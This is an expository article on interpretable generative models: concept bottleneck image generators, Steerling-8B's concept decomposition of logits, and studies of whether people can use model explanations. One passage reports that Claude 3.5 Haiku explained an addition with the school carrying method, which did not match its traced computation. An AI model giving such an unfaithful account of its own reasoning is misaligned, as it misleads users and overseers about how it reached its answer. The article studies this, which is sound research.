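# Generative models with human-understandable intermediate steps, and whether people can use their explanations

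## What counts as an understandable intermediate step

A generative model is a computer model, trained on large amounts of data, that produces text, images or other data instead of choosing among fixed labels. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which generate text, and image generators turn a written description into a picture. Such a model carries out billions of arithmetic operations between input and output, and hardly any of them mean anything to a person. Some researchers therefore build models in which part of the process takes a form people can read: named concepts inside the network, a program or plan, or written reasoning. An intermediate step is anything readable of this kind that a model produces or computes on the way to its output. Often a step either describes what really produced the output or is something a person can use, but not both.

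### From input to output

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the text, the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the token at that position together with its context. From the hidden state the model then computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the logit of a token *y* as

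ℓ(*y*) = *h* · *W*(*y*),

where *h* is the hidden state and *W*(*y*) is a list of learned weights that belongs to *y*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A standard formula turns all the logits into probabilities, and the higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

Most language models generate text one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the longer text becomes the input for the next round. A text diffusion model instead starts with every position blank and fills them in over a number of rounds. Developers train it by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage, anywhere from none to all, and having it restore them. Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it bit by bit.

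A token-by-token model that writes its working before its answer has that working in its input when it generates the answer. A basic diffusion model doesn't have to generate text in order, so it can fill in the answer while the lines above it are still blank.

### One question, three kinds of step

If 3 pens cost 2 euros, then 12 pens cost 8 euros. A model asked for the price of 12 pens could accompany its answer with any of the following.

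| Form | What a reader might see |
|---|---|
| Active concepts | prices (strong), arithmetic (strong), stationery (weak) |
| Program | `12 / 3 * 2` |
| Written trace | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs 2 euros. Four times 2 is 8, so the answer is 8. |

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a quantity that helps produce the output, together with a plain-language description of what the quantity represents. In some designs, a logit can be split into the contributions of the separate concepts, plus a remainder that no named concept accounts for. Suppose the logit of the token "8" is 10, of which arithmetic contributes 5, prices 3 and the remainder 2 (the figures are invented). These contributions add up to the full logit, but they don't show that the solution requires dividing 12 by 3. If the question had asked about 15 pens, much the same concepts would have been active,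 but the answer would have been 10. A finer list might include "division", but the reader still wouldn't know which number to divide by which.

Only the program and the trace are sequences of steps toward the answer, in which later lines use the results of earlier ones. The concept list describes what the computation is about. It can contain an entry that does not belong, such as "football", but its entries have no order, so there is no point at which the working first goes wrong.

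The program and the written trace also differ in what does the arithmetic. In the method that *PAL* (2022) introduced, the language model writes a Python program and separate software, called an interpreter, runs it. The method divides the work this way because language models often made arithmetic mistakes even after breaking a problem down correctly. The interpreter calculates `12 / 3 * 2` to get 8, whereas the model generates the 8 at the end of the written trace as a continuation of the preceding sentences.

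### Built-in steps and after-the-fact explanations

A model can write the explanation that accompanies its answer either before or after producing the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two orders using *x* for the input, *z* for the explanation and *y* for the output. A predict-then-explain system produces *y* from *x* alone, then writes *z* from *x* and *y*. An explain-then-predict system writes *z* first, then produces *y* from *x* and *z*.

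In the predict-then-explain order, the explanation comes after the output and so cannot have influenced it. If the explanation is accurate, something other than its place in the process must have made it so. The explain-then-predict order makes the explanation part of the process, but doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it, because the model still has access to *x* when it produces *y*. A model may get from the pens question to 8 directly, without using the trace, and only an experiment can show whether it did. Having an interpreter run a program prevents this, since the interpreter receives the program but not the question, although the program does not explain why the model wrote it rather than another. Concept bottlenecks route the computation through a layer of named concepts, but usually let some information bypass that layer through a remainder.

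A recent and more ambitious after-the-fact method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of a language model. One turns a hidden state into a few fragments of English, and the other turns the English back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the numbers come out close to the original hidden state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test by identifying the hidden state without saying anything true about it, much as a nickname can pick out the right person and describe them wrongly. The test also doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could have settled on a code that means nothing to a human reader. To prevent this, the developers started from ordinary summaries and penalised drift away from them.

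Madsen and colleagues, who develop models with built-in concepts at Guide Labs, argue that after-the-fact explanation methods are weak because nobody trained the model to make the explanation valid. They propose training for validity and testing it by using the explanation alone to predict how far a logit will move when someone changes a concept by hand, then making the change and comparing the result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had earlier warned against trusting any built-in explanation without checking it. Many researchers had treated attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each input word, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this. The two positions are compatible, because building in a step only makes it possible for that step to affect the output, and changing it by hand tests whether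 it does.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usability

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Earlier work often conflated the two. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Sun adds utility, or usability, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a concrete goal. Having one of these properties does not guarantee having the others.

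*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an explanation that is readable but unfaithful. Researchers traced the internal computation of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had used the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The paths the researchers found do not resemble that method, though tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and cannot rule out other paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums without such help.

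*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility (2024)* gives a reason to expect more cases like this, since training on human approval may reward explanations that sound right, whether or not they match what the model did. Soundness is a separate property. The trace "12 / 3 is 5, and 5 times 2 is 8" is invalid arithmetic, although the answer is correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school problems whose traces a program can check line by line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. They add that this does not measure faithfulness, since an invalid written derivation does not show what the network computed internally.

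At the other extreme, an explanation can be faithful but unreadable. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one could explain any output of a neural network by listing every function the network applied to the input. For the pens, that would mean listing all the multiplications behind the 8, which would be completely accurate but of no use to anyone. Tools that condense such a list only partly solve this problem. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the computations it traced took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

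An explanation can be faithful and readable and still not help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula, so showing it fully explained every prediction. Some participants saw a formula with two features, bathrooms and floor area, some saw one with eight, and others saw only the prediction.

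People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula's figures had drawn attention away from the apartment. A price formula is not a generative model, and the size of these effects may be different for chatbots. But people can fail to benefit from seeing a whole model even when it has only two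 features, so it isn't safe to assume that they will benefit from seeing a page of reasoning.

Some researchers would tie faithfulness and use more closely together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to call an explanation faithful if people or programs that see it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Its test compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. The proposal is concrete, but a poor score from human observers is ambiguous, because it may reflect the reader more than the explanation. The eight-feature formula was as faithful as the two-feature one, yet the people who saw it were the worst of all at guessing the model's predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch a model's predictions and explanations change. Afterwards they predicted its output on new texts only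 slightly better than chance, with or without explanations, even when the model was linear.

### Four things a user may want to do

"Usable" is too broad to test, because an explanation that helps with one task may be useless for another. Four tasks cover most of what people want from an intermediate step.

One use of an explanation is to predict what the model will output, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They describe two tests of this. In forward simulation, the person studies some explained examples and then predicts the output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and explanation, and predicts what happens when the input changes. For instance, if the 12 pens become 13, a reader of the program would expect 8.67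 euros, while a reader of the trace, with its groups of three, might expect the model to round up to five groups and answer 10.

Judging whether an answer is correct is a different task. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a higher acceptance rate is not a sign of success. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces made people accept more of a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

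A user may also need to locate an error. Suppose the trace contains the steps "twelve pens make four groups" and "four times 2 is 6". A user can reject the 6 by doing the sum in their head, without reading the trace, or may read the trace and sense a mistake without being able to identify the line. Studies therefore score error detection and localisation separately.

The last task is to correct the output, which depends on the model as well as the person. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged an answer and, if they thought it was wrong, gave feedback at the step where they saw the error. The experiment measured how often participants classified answers correctly and, separately, the share of wrong answers that their feedback corrected. If the model's answer never depended on the faulty step,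 a user can find and fix that step and still get the same wrong answer.

Whether a step must be faithful depends on the task. People can correct an output by editing a step only if the output depends on that step, but they can judge an answer without this dependence. A valid derivation of 8 shows that 8 is right, however the model got it. Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme example, a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users judge the answers but would never accurately describe how the model reached them, so good performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

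Asking people whether they like an explanation does not measure how well they can do any of the four tasks. Each task has a result that somebody can check: the model's next output, the correct answer, the position of the error or the repaired output. A rating has no such check, and a trace that reads smoothly but is wrong can earn a high one. Hase and Bansal collected ratings alongside their simulation tests, which used classifiers of text and tabular data, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. Participants rated an explanation that combined several methods among the best, but it brought no clear improvement in the tests.

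The same gap appears with language models. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it containing a planted error. The most popular format, which states a plan and then carries it out, got 26% of the votes, compared with 22% for a plain step-by-step trace. But participants identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time with the most popular format, compared with 95.5% with the plain trace.

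## Image generators that pass through named concepts

The concept bottleneck began as a design for classifiers, which choose among fixed labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea in which one part of the network predicts a set of human-chosen concepts from an input *x*, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and another part predicts the label from those concepts alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). In their medical example, *x* is an x-ray of a knee, *ĉ* is a list of ten clinical findings such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and *ŷ* is a grade for the severity of arthritis.

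To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, its designers resize one layer so that it has a single unit per concept, and train it on examples that carry both a label and concept annotations. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the network's error. Here the loss has two parts, one for the label and one for the concepts:

*L* = *L*(label) + λ · *L*(concepts).

If λ is close to zero, the units need not represent the concepts they are named after. With a suitable λ, the model can use named concepts with little loss of accuracy. On x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

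This design lets a person intervene. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray, she can set that concept to "absent" and the grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they raised accuracy well above that of the ordinary network. They also explain why *f* must predict the label from the concepts alone. If *f* also received the x-ray, it could still pick up the false spur from the image, so nobody could change that concept in isolation.

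### Why an image needs a remainder

Radiologists use those same clinical findings to assess the arthritis grade, so a classifier needs little else. A portrait generator needs much more information than its named concepts provide. Eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "smiling" and "wavy hair", have 256 possible combinations, whereas a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. Adding more concepts helps only a little, because no practical list could specify where each strand of hair falls. The generator has to get that detail from somewhere else, and the obvious solution is the kind of side channel that Koh and colleagues had warned about.

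*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the side channel but tries to control what goes into it. Its bottleneck has a known part, with one component per named concept, and an unknown part for everything else, a split that Madsen and colleagues later adopted for language models. When Ismail and colleagues removed the unknown part from a face generator, image quality fell sharply. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images, rose to 44.1. Their complete bottleneck models of other types scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on the same set of faces.

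### Inside the bottleneck

The part of the generator before the bottleneck turns its input into a list of numbers, *h*. From *h* the bottleneck computes two further lists for each concept *i*: *w*ᵢ⁺, which represents the concept as present, and *w*ᵢ⁻, which represents it as absent. A small network reads both lists and estimates the probability *ĉ*ᵢ that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two lists in that proportion:

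*w*ᵢ = *ĉ*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*ᵢ) · *w*ᵢ⁻.

A separate network computes one more list, *u*, for the remainder. The last part of the generator produces the image from *u* and all the mixed lists.

Three losses shape this process during training:

*L* = *L*(task) + α · *L*(concept) + β · *L*(orthogonality).

The weights α and β set how much the second and third count. The task loss is whatever the type of generator normally uses to learn to produce realistic images. The concept loss compares each probability with the annotation *c*ᵢ, which is 1 if the training image shows the concept and 0 if it does not:

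*L*(concept) = −[*c*ᵢ · log *ĉ*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) · log(1 − *ĉ*ᵢ)].

For a face annotated as smiling, a predicted probability of 0.9 for "smiling" gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so training pushes the probabilities toward the annotations.

The orthogonality loss is there to stop the remainder from duplicating the named concepts. If *u* also contained the smile, the last part of the generator could read it there and ignore a user who switched "smiling" off. For *k* concepts, the loss on one image is

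*L*(orthogonality) = (1/*k*) · Σᵢ |cos(*w*ᵢ, *u*)|,

where the cosine is 0 when two lists, treated as arrows in space, are at right angles, and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line. Training therefore pushes the remainder to point in a different direction from every named concept.

Two lists of numbers can be at right angles and still contain the same information. Let *s* be the strength of a smile, and suppose the concept's list is (*s*, 0) and the remainder's is (0, *s*). These are at right angles for every value of *s*, yet each contains all the information about the smile. The loss therefore rules out only one kind of duplication, but it still helps in practice. When Ismail and colleagues trained a model without it, their measure of steering success fell from 25.6% to 19.9%. Removing the concept loss lowered it more, to 11.0%.

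The loss also does not separate the named concepts from one another. The bottleneck computes both lists for "smiling" from the whole of *h*, so they can also contain information about the hair or the background. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called concept leakage, as a limitation of their design.

### Three types of generator

The same layer fits into several kinds of image generator, but its position varies. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. The bottleneck becomes the decoder's first layer. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The bottleneck's output becomes the generator's input. Ismail and colleagues had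 to add an encoder to the GAN so that it could learn concepts from annotated photographs.

Diffusion models are the awkward case. Most use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a compact form and then expands it again. Ismail and colleagues put the bottleneck just after the middle, where the representation is most compact. But a U-Net also has skip connections, which carry detail from the shrinking half directly to the expanding half. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the final step as

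ε = *g*(*h*(post), *s*),

where ε is the noise to remove, *h*(post) is what comes out of the bottleneck and *s* is the detail from the skip connections. So there is a second path around the named concepts, and since it never enters the bottleneck, the orthogonality loss doesn't apply to it.

### Switching on "smiling"

In a hypothetical example, a bottleneck GAN generates an unsmiling face with a probability of 0.1 for "smiling". The list for that concept is one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent". If a user changes the 0.1 to 1, the list becomes equal to *w*⁺. The lists for the other concepts and the remainder stay unchanged, and the last part of the generator produces the whole image again.

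Ideally, the new image shows the same person with a smile. The unchanged lists make this more likely, but no loss penalises the generator for altering something else. Smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, and Celeb-A, the face dataset that Ismail and colleagues used, has separate concepts for high cheekbones and an open mouth. The edit may change both in the image without changing their scores, which the bottleneck computed before the edit, so the displayed scores could misdescribe the face. A diffusion model recomputes the concepts in every round of denoising, so the user's value has to replace the computed one each time.

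The edit may also fail. To measure how often it works, Ismail and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real images. They generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect the concept, then switched the concept on, generated the images again and counted how many now showed it. For "smiling", the GAN with a bottleneck succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best conventional GAN, which takes the wanted concepts as an extra input.

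These are the success rates on Celeb-A, averaged over concepts. For each type of generator, the conventional figure is the best result among the competing methods tested.

| Generator | Bottleneck, 8 concepts | Conventional, 8 concepts | Bottleneck, 40 concepts | Conventional, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 25.6% | 9.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion model | 13.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
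| Variational autoencoder | 16.3% | 5.9% | 15.5% | 5.3% |

The bottleneck model outperformed the alternatives in every comparison in the table, and its performance declined much less as the number of concepts grew. But even with the best model, roughly three in four edits failed. Success rates for single concepts varied widely. The bottleneck GAN succeeded 53.7% of the time with "male" but only 8.2% with "mouth open", where a conventional GAN reached 13.5%. When the researchers changed five concepts at once, the same conventional GAN scored higher, at 55.0% to 36.0%. The test also ignores unintended changes, so an edit that adds the smile but turns the face into a different person's counts as a success.

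Image quality barely changed. On Celeb-A, the FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN (StyleGAN2) and from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, while the variational autoencoder improved from 8.4 to 8.2. The main drawback is that, in principle, every training image needs concept labels, but a GAN trained with labels for about 20% of its images was as steerable as one with labels for all of them.

### Whether the scores describe the image

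Ismail and colleagues also wanted the scores to show a reader what an image is based on. To check this, they generated 50 images, intervened on two concepts in each and judged by eye whether the result matched. It did in 87% of cases for the variational autoencoder on faces and in 96% for the diffusion model on coloured digits. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 19.4% measured with classifiers for "smiling" in the same type of model. One possible reason is that the classifier test used only images that lacked the concept, while the 50 images were random, so some may already have shown what the researchers asked for. They had also picked "male" and "smiling" because these were easy to judge. The check involved no outside participants and is little evidence of how well a user would do.

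In another experiment, they planted errors in the training data by swapping the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, and labelling 1,000 pictures of cups of water as "empty". The resulting model produced images in Van Gogh's style when they switched on "Thomas Kinkade", and put water in cups that were supposed to be empty. By comparing the scores with the image, the researchers could trace these errors to the faulty labels, which they could then confirm in the data. A standard text-to-image model with the same fault about cups gave them no comparable clue. Having named concepts made the faults easier to trace, although the researchers knew in advance which labels were wrong and the model had only four such concepts.

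### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Training a new generator just to add named concepts is wasteful when good generators already exist. In 2025 Kulkarni and colleagues proposed two ways to add concepts to a trained generator. One is the concept-bottleneck autoencoder, which sits between two of the generator's stages. It converts the latent vector into concept scores plus a remainder, then converts these back into a latent vector from which the later stage draws the image. *CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as its point of comparison and argues that the remainder makes the effect of changing a concept less predictable.

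Training the autoencoder requires no photographs because the generator can produce as many images as needed. A classifier predicts which concepts each generated image shows, and its predictions serve as the labels. Nobody has to annotate the images, but the classifier's mistakes become part of what the concepts mean. For faces, Kim and colleagues used a classifier trained on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of the celebrity dataset. They report an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work.

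The other method, the concept controller, does not alter the generator's path. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies this line of work to generating molecules, describes the controller as a module that predicts the concepts directly from the latent vector. To add a smile, the software computes which small changes to the latent vector would raise the module's score for "smiling", makes them and passes the altered vector to the generator. The new image stays close to the old one because the changes are small.

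Scores mean different things in the two methods. With the autoencoder, the image comes from a vector rebuilt from the scores and the remainder, so the scores can affect the image. The controller only reads the latent vector, so its scores are a kind of after-the-fact explanation. Ismail and colleagues had earlier criticised such explanations because a small network may accurately predict a feature from a model's internal numbers even if the model's output does not rely on that feature.

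Editing through a controller has a related weakness. The technique borrows from adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to fool a classifier. Oueslati and colleagues point out that such a change can alter a classifier's prediction even when the image looks the same to a person. Similarly, a controller could detect a smile in a generated face that has none, so a fair test has to check the image with a separate classifier or a human judge.

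A related approach uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Developers usually have to work out what each feature means afterwards. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds concepts with names chosen in advance. In tests on UnCLIP, a diffusion model that generates new images from an existing one, the researchers turned up one feature at a time and compared the result with the 16 images that activated that feature most. The average similarity rose slightly, from 0.642 to 0.659 in one version of the test and from 0.654 to 0.664 in another. The researchers chose this measure partly because steering sometimes produced images full of noise.

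### Closing the side channels

Kim and colleagues tried to get rid of the remainder altogether. Their system, CoCo-Bot, learns an energy function for each concept, a score that is low when a latent vector fits the concept and high when it does not. To generate a face, the software starts from a random vector *v* and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the weighted sum

*E*(*v*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ(*v*).

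A user sets *a*ᵢ to 1 to request a concept or to −0.001 to request its absence. A trained StyleGAN2 then generates the face from the resulting vector.

With eight concepts and 5,000 generated faces, 75.7% of the concepts matched the request, compared with 74.4% for the concept-bottleneck autoencoder. The FID was 9.74, compared with 9.77. Guessing would get about half of evenly balanced yes-or-no concepts right, so these percentages are not comparable with the steering rates in the table above. The 1.3-point lead is too small to show that removing the remainder helped.

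CoCo-Bot probably also still uses information that the named concepts don't capture. Kim and colleagues describe all information as passing through those concepts, but every energy function takes the whole latent vector as input, and that vector begins as random noise. Two faces with identical settings for all eight concepts can have different noses, and the difference has to come from the noise. The unnamed information has moved from the bottleneck to this starting noise, which would explain why CoCo-Bot keeps its image quality, whereas removing the unknown channel ruined the image quality of Ismail and colleagues' GAN.

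Work from 2026 mostly concentrates on the named part. In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) replace probabilities with yes-or-no values. A probability can carry extra information in its decimals, so 0.81 and 0.84 both mean "smiling" to a reader but can affect the generator's output differently. Yes-or-no values prevent this. Their layer can also generate an image directly from a chosen set of concepts, whereas earlier ones could only modify concepts in an existing input. They tested switching concepts off as well as on, and report that steering improved consistently.

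*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that diffusion models should not hold their concepts in a layer inside the network, because such a layer suits generators that work in one step better than those that take many. Its method, CBDiffuse, gives the concepts their own channels in the compressed representation that the model denoises, so each round of denoising works on the concepts themselves. CBDiffuse steered generation better than earlier methods on both CelebA-HQ and the bird photographs.

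Oueslati and colleagues built a system that looks for the smallest change to an image that would have reversed a classifier's decision. Users switch concepts on or off in a diffusion model with a bottleneck, and two additions limit unwanted changes elsewhere in the image. One is a penalty for moving away from the original image. The other is a mask, recalculated during denoising, that confines changes to the regions most relevant to the decision. On tests that included Celeb-A, the edits reversed the decision at least as often as those of methods that rely on a separate classifier, and they stayed visually closer to the original. Both additions act on the image directly, so the named concepts are only partly responsible when an edit leaves the rest of a face unchanged.

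## Language models that pass through named concepts

A language model's last step is the multiplication *h* · *W*(*y*), which turns the hidden state *h* into a logit for each token *y*. If designers put the bottleneck just before that step, they can calculate how much each concept adds to each token's logit. In an image generator, more layers lie between the bottleneck and the picture, so nobody can calculate by hand what switching on "smiling" will do to the pixels. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (learned numbers), has its bottleneck just before the last step. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues followed with a technical report in June.

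### Earlier models for text and proteins

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of named concepts to existing language models. Some of these models classify texts, for example sorting film reviews into positive and negative. ChatGPT supplied the concepts, 208 of them for the film reviews. The researchers scored each text by its similarity to each concept, using a sentence-embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Asking a language model whether each concept applied to each text would have taken more than 266 million queries for one of the larger datasets. On all four datasets the classifiers came within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary ones, and on two they did slightly better.

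Part of this accuracy comes from a correction that also changes what the concepts mean. ChatGPT listed concepts separately for each class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class. If "excellent acting" is on the positive list, a negative review that praises the acting scores zero for it. The model therefore learns something closer to "excellent acting in a positive review", which is a form of concept leakage. The correction raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%.

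Sun and colleagues also built text-generating models that performed about as well as ordinary ones. They used a chatbot's concept layer to detect toxic queries and control its replies.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design* (Ismail et al., 2024) applied the idea to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The model learns by filling in hidden parts of a chain, called tokens. One layer has a single neuron for each concept, and a linear map predicts the tokens from weighted sums of the concept values. Changing a concept's value by hand shifted the desired property of the generated proteins three times as much as the comparison methods did. The models had between 24 million and 3 billion parameters and predicted hidden tokens about as well as conventional models.

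### A library of 33,732 concepts

A general language model needs far more concepts than a classifier of film reviews, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing list that was broad enough. They built one from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code. They split the documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with some 10 to 15 short phrases. The tags for a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon in a video game included "streaks", "random-generation" and "informational-guide". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

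Software grouped these tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same cluster. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings. The same model wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, the library had 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, though about 80 describe tone.

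Human raters checked a sample of the names, but the model also depends on its training text being labelled correctly. To label all 1.5 trillion tokens, Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to assign concepts to about 11 billion passages. A language model then rated the relevance of the assigned concepts from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 means "moderately present". The average was 2.94 on passages the labelling model had not seen in training, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the original tags.

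The labels also apply to a whole passage, without showing which words express the concept. They record only which concepts are present, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that the labelling model failed to detect it.

### Writing in blocks of 64 tokens

Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model that fills in text one block of 64 tokens at a time. The computation at each position can use text before or after it within the block, but only earlier text outside the block. Once a block is complete, the model can store the results and reuse them for later blocks, as token-by-token models do. Earlier block-based designs had to process a clean copy of the text alongside the masked one during training. Madsen and colleagues leave out the clean copy, which roughly halves the computation needed for training.

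They chose diffusion partly because concepts usually concern phrases, and a diffusion model predicts several tokens together. They also chose it because diffusion training replaces words with a mask, which teaches the model to handle missing words. This makes it easier to find out which words in a prompt influenced the output, by masking a word and seeing how a logit changes. Ordinary token-by-token models never encounter masks in training, so masking a word may show little about that word's influence on their output.

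Steerling-8B's software estimates this influence with a method called integrated gradients. It moves in small steps from the numbers that represent the mask to those that represent the word, adding up the logit's sensitivity along the way. The training that Madsen and colleagues describe uses masks and real words but not mixtures of the two, so it covers only the ends of this path, although they describe it as a path through states the model was trained on.

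### Splitting a logit into concepts

The concept module sits between the last layer of the main network and the output step. Two small networks read the hidden state *h*. One estimates a probability *k*ᵢ for each named concept, and the other estimates a probability *u*ⱼ for each of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops on its own during training. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned list of numbers as long as *h*, written *K*ᵢ for named concepts and *U*ⱼ for unnamed ones. The module multiplies each embedding by its probability and adds up the results:

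*k̂* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ · *K*ᵢ and *û* = Σⱼ *u*ⱼ · *U*ⱼ.

These two sums do not exactly reproduce the hidden state. The module therefore also carries a leftover, ε = *h* − *k̂* − *û*, and passes on

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + ε.

The output step only multiplies and adds, so each logit splits in the same way. The contribution of named concept *i* to the logit of token *y* is φᵢ(*y*) = *k*ᵢ · (*K*ᵢ · *W*(*y*)), and the complete equation is

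ℓ(*y*) = Σᵢ φᵢ(*y*) + ρ(*y*),

where the remainder ρ(*y*) combines the unnamed concepts and the leftover. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

An invented example shows how this works. A model is about to name the currency in a sentence about the price of pens. The word "euros" gets 2.1 from prices, 0.9 from arithmetic, 0.6 from Europe and 0.4 from the remainder, so its logit is 4.0. The logit of "dollars" is 3.5. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "euros" is

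*e*^4.0 / (*e*^4.0 + *e*^3.5) ≈ 0.62.

Removing Europe lowers the logit of "euros" to 3.4 and its probability to 0.48, which makes "dollars" slightly more likely. A reader can work this out from the list of contributions without rerunning the model.

The example assumes that Europe contributes nothing to "dollars", but in Steerling-8B an active concept can raise or lower the logit of any token. If Europe had been lowering "dollars" by 0.3, removing it would also have raised that logit to 3.8, and the probability of "euros" would have fallen to 0.40. The leftover, ε, must also stay fixed during the edit. It is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for, so recalculating it after removing Europe would restore the missing 0.6.

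### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

*L* = *L*(text) + *L*(concept) + *L*(reconstruction) + *L*(independence).

The text loss measures how well the model restores masked tokens, using *h̄* instead of *h*. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels. Because a label covers a whole passage, the loss first combines the probabilities *k*(*t*) of a concept at each masked token *t* into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

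*P* = 1 − Πₜ (1 − *k*(*t*)).

If the concept has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens, *P* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can therefore satisfy a label by detecting the concept at a single token.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent whatever part of the hidden state the correct named concepts do not cover, which shrinks the leftover. Dropout randomly removes parts of the leftover during training, which trains the model to rely on it even less.

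The independence loss is meant to stop the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. It penalises numbers in *û* that rise and fall together with numbers in *k̂* from one token to the next. This is stricter than the right-angle rule that Ismail and colleagues used for images, because two lists can be at right angles even if both contain the strength *s* of a smile. The independence loss would penalise such lists, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if *s* is positive as often as negative, *s*² can be uncorrelated with *s* and still determine how far *s* is from zero.

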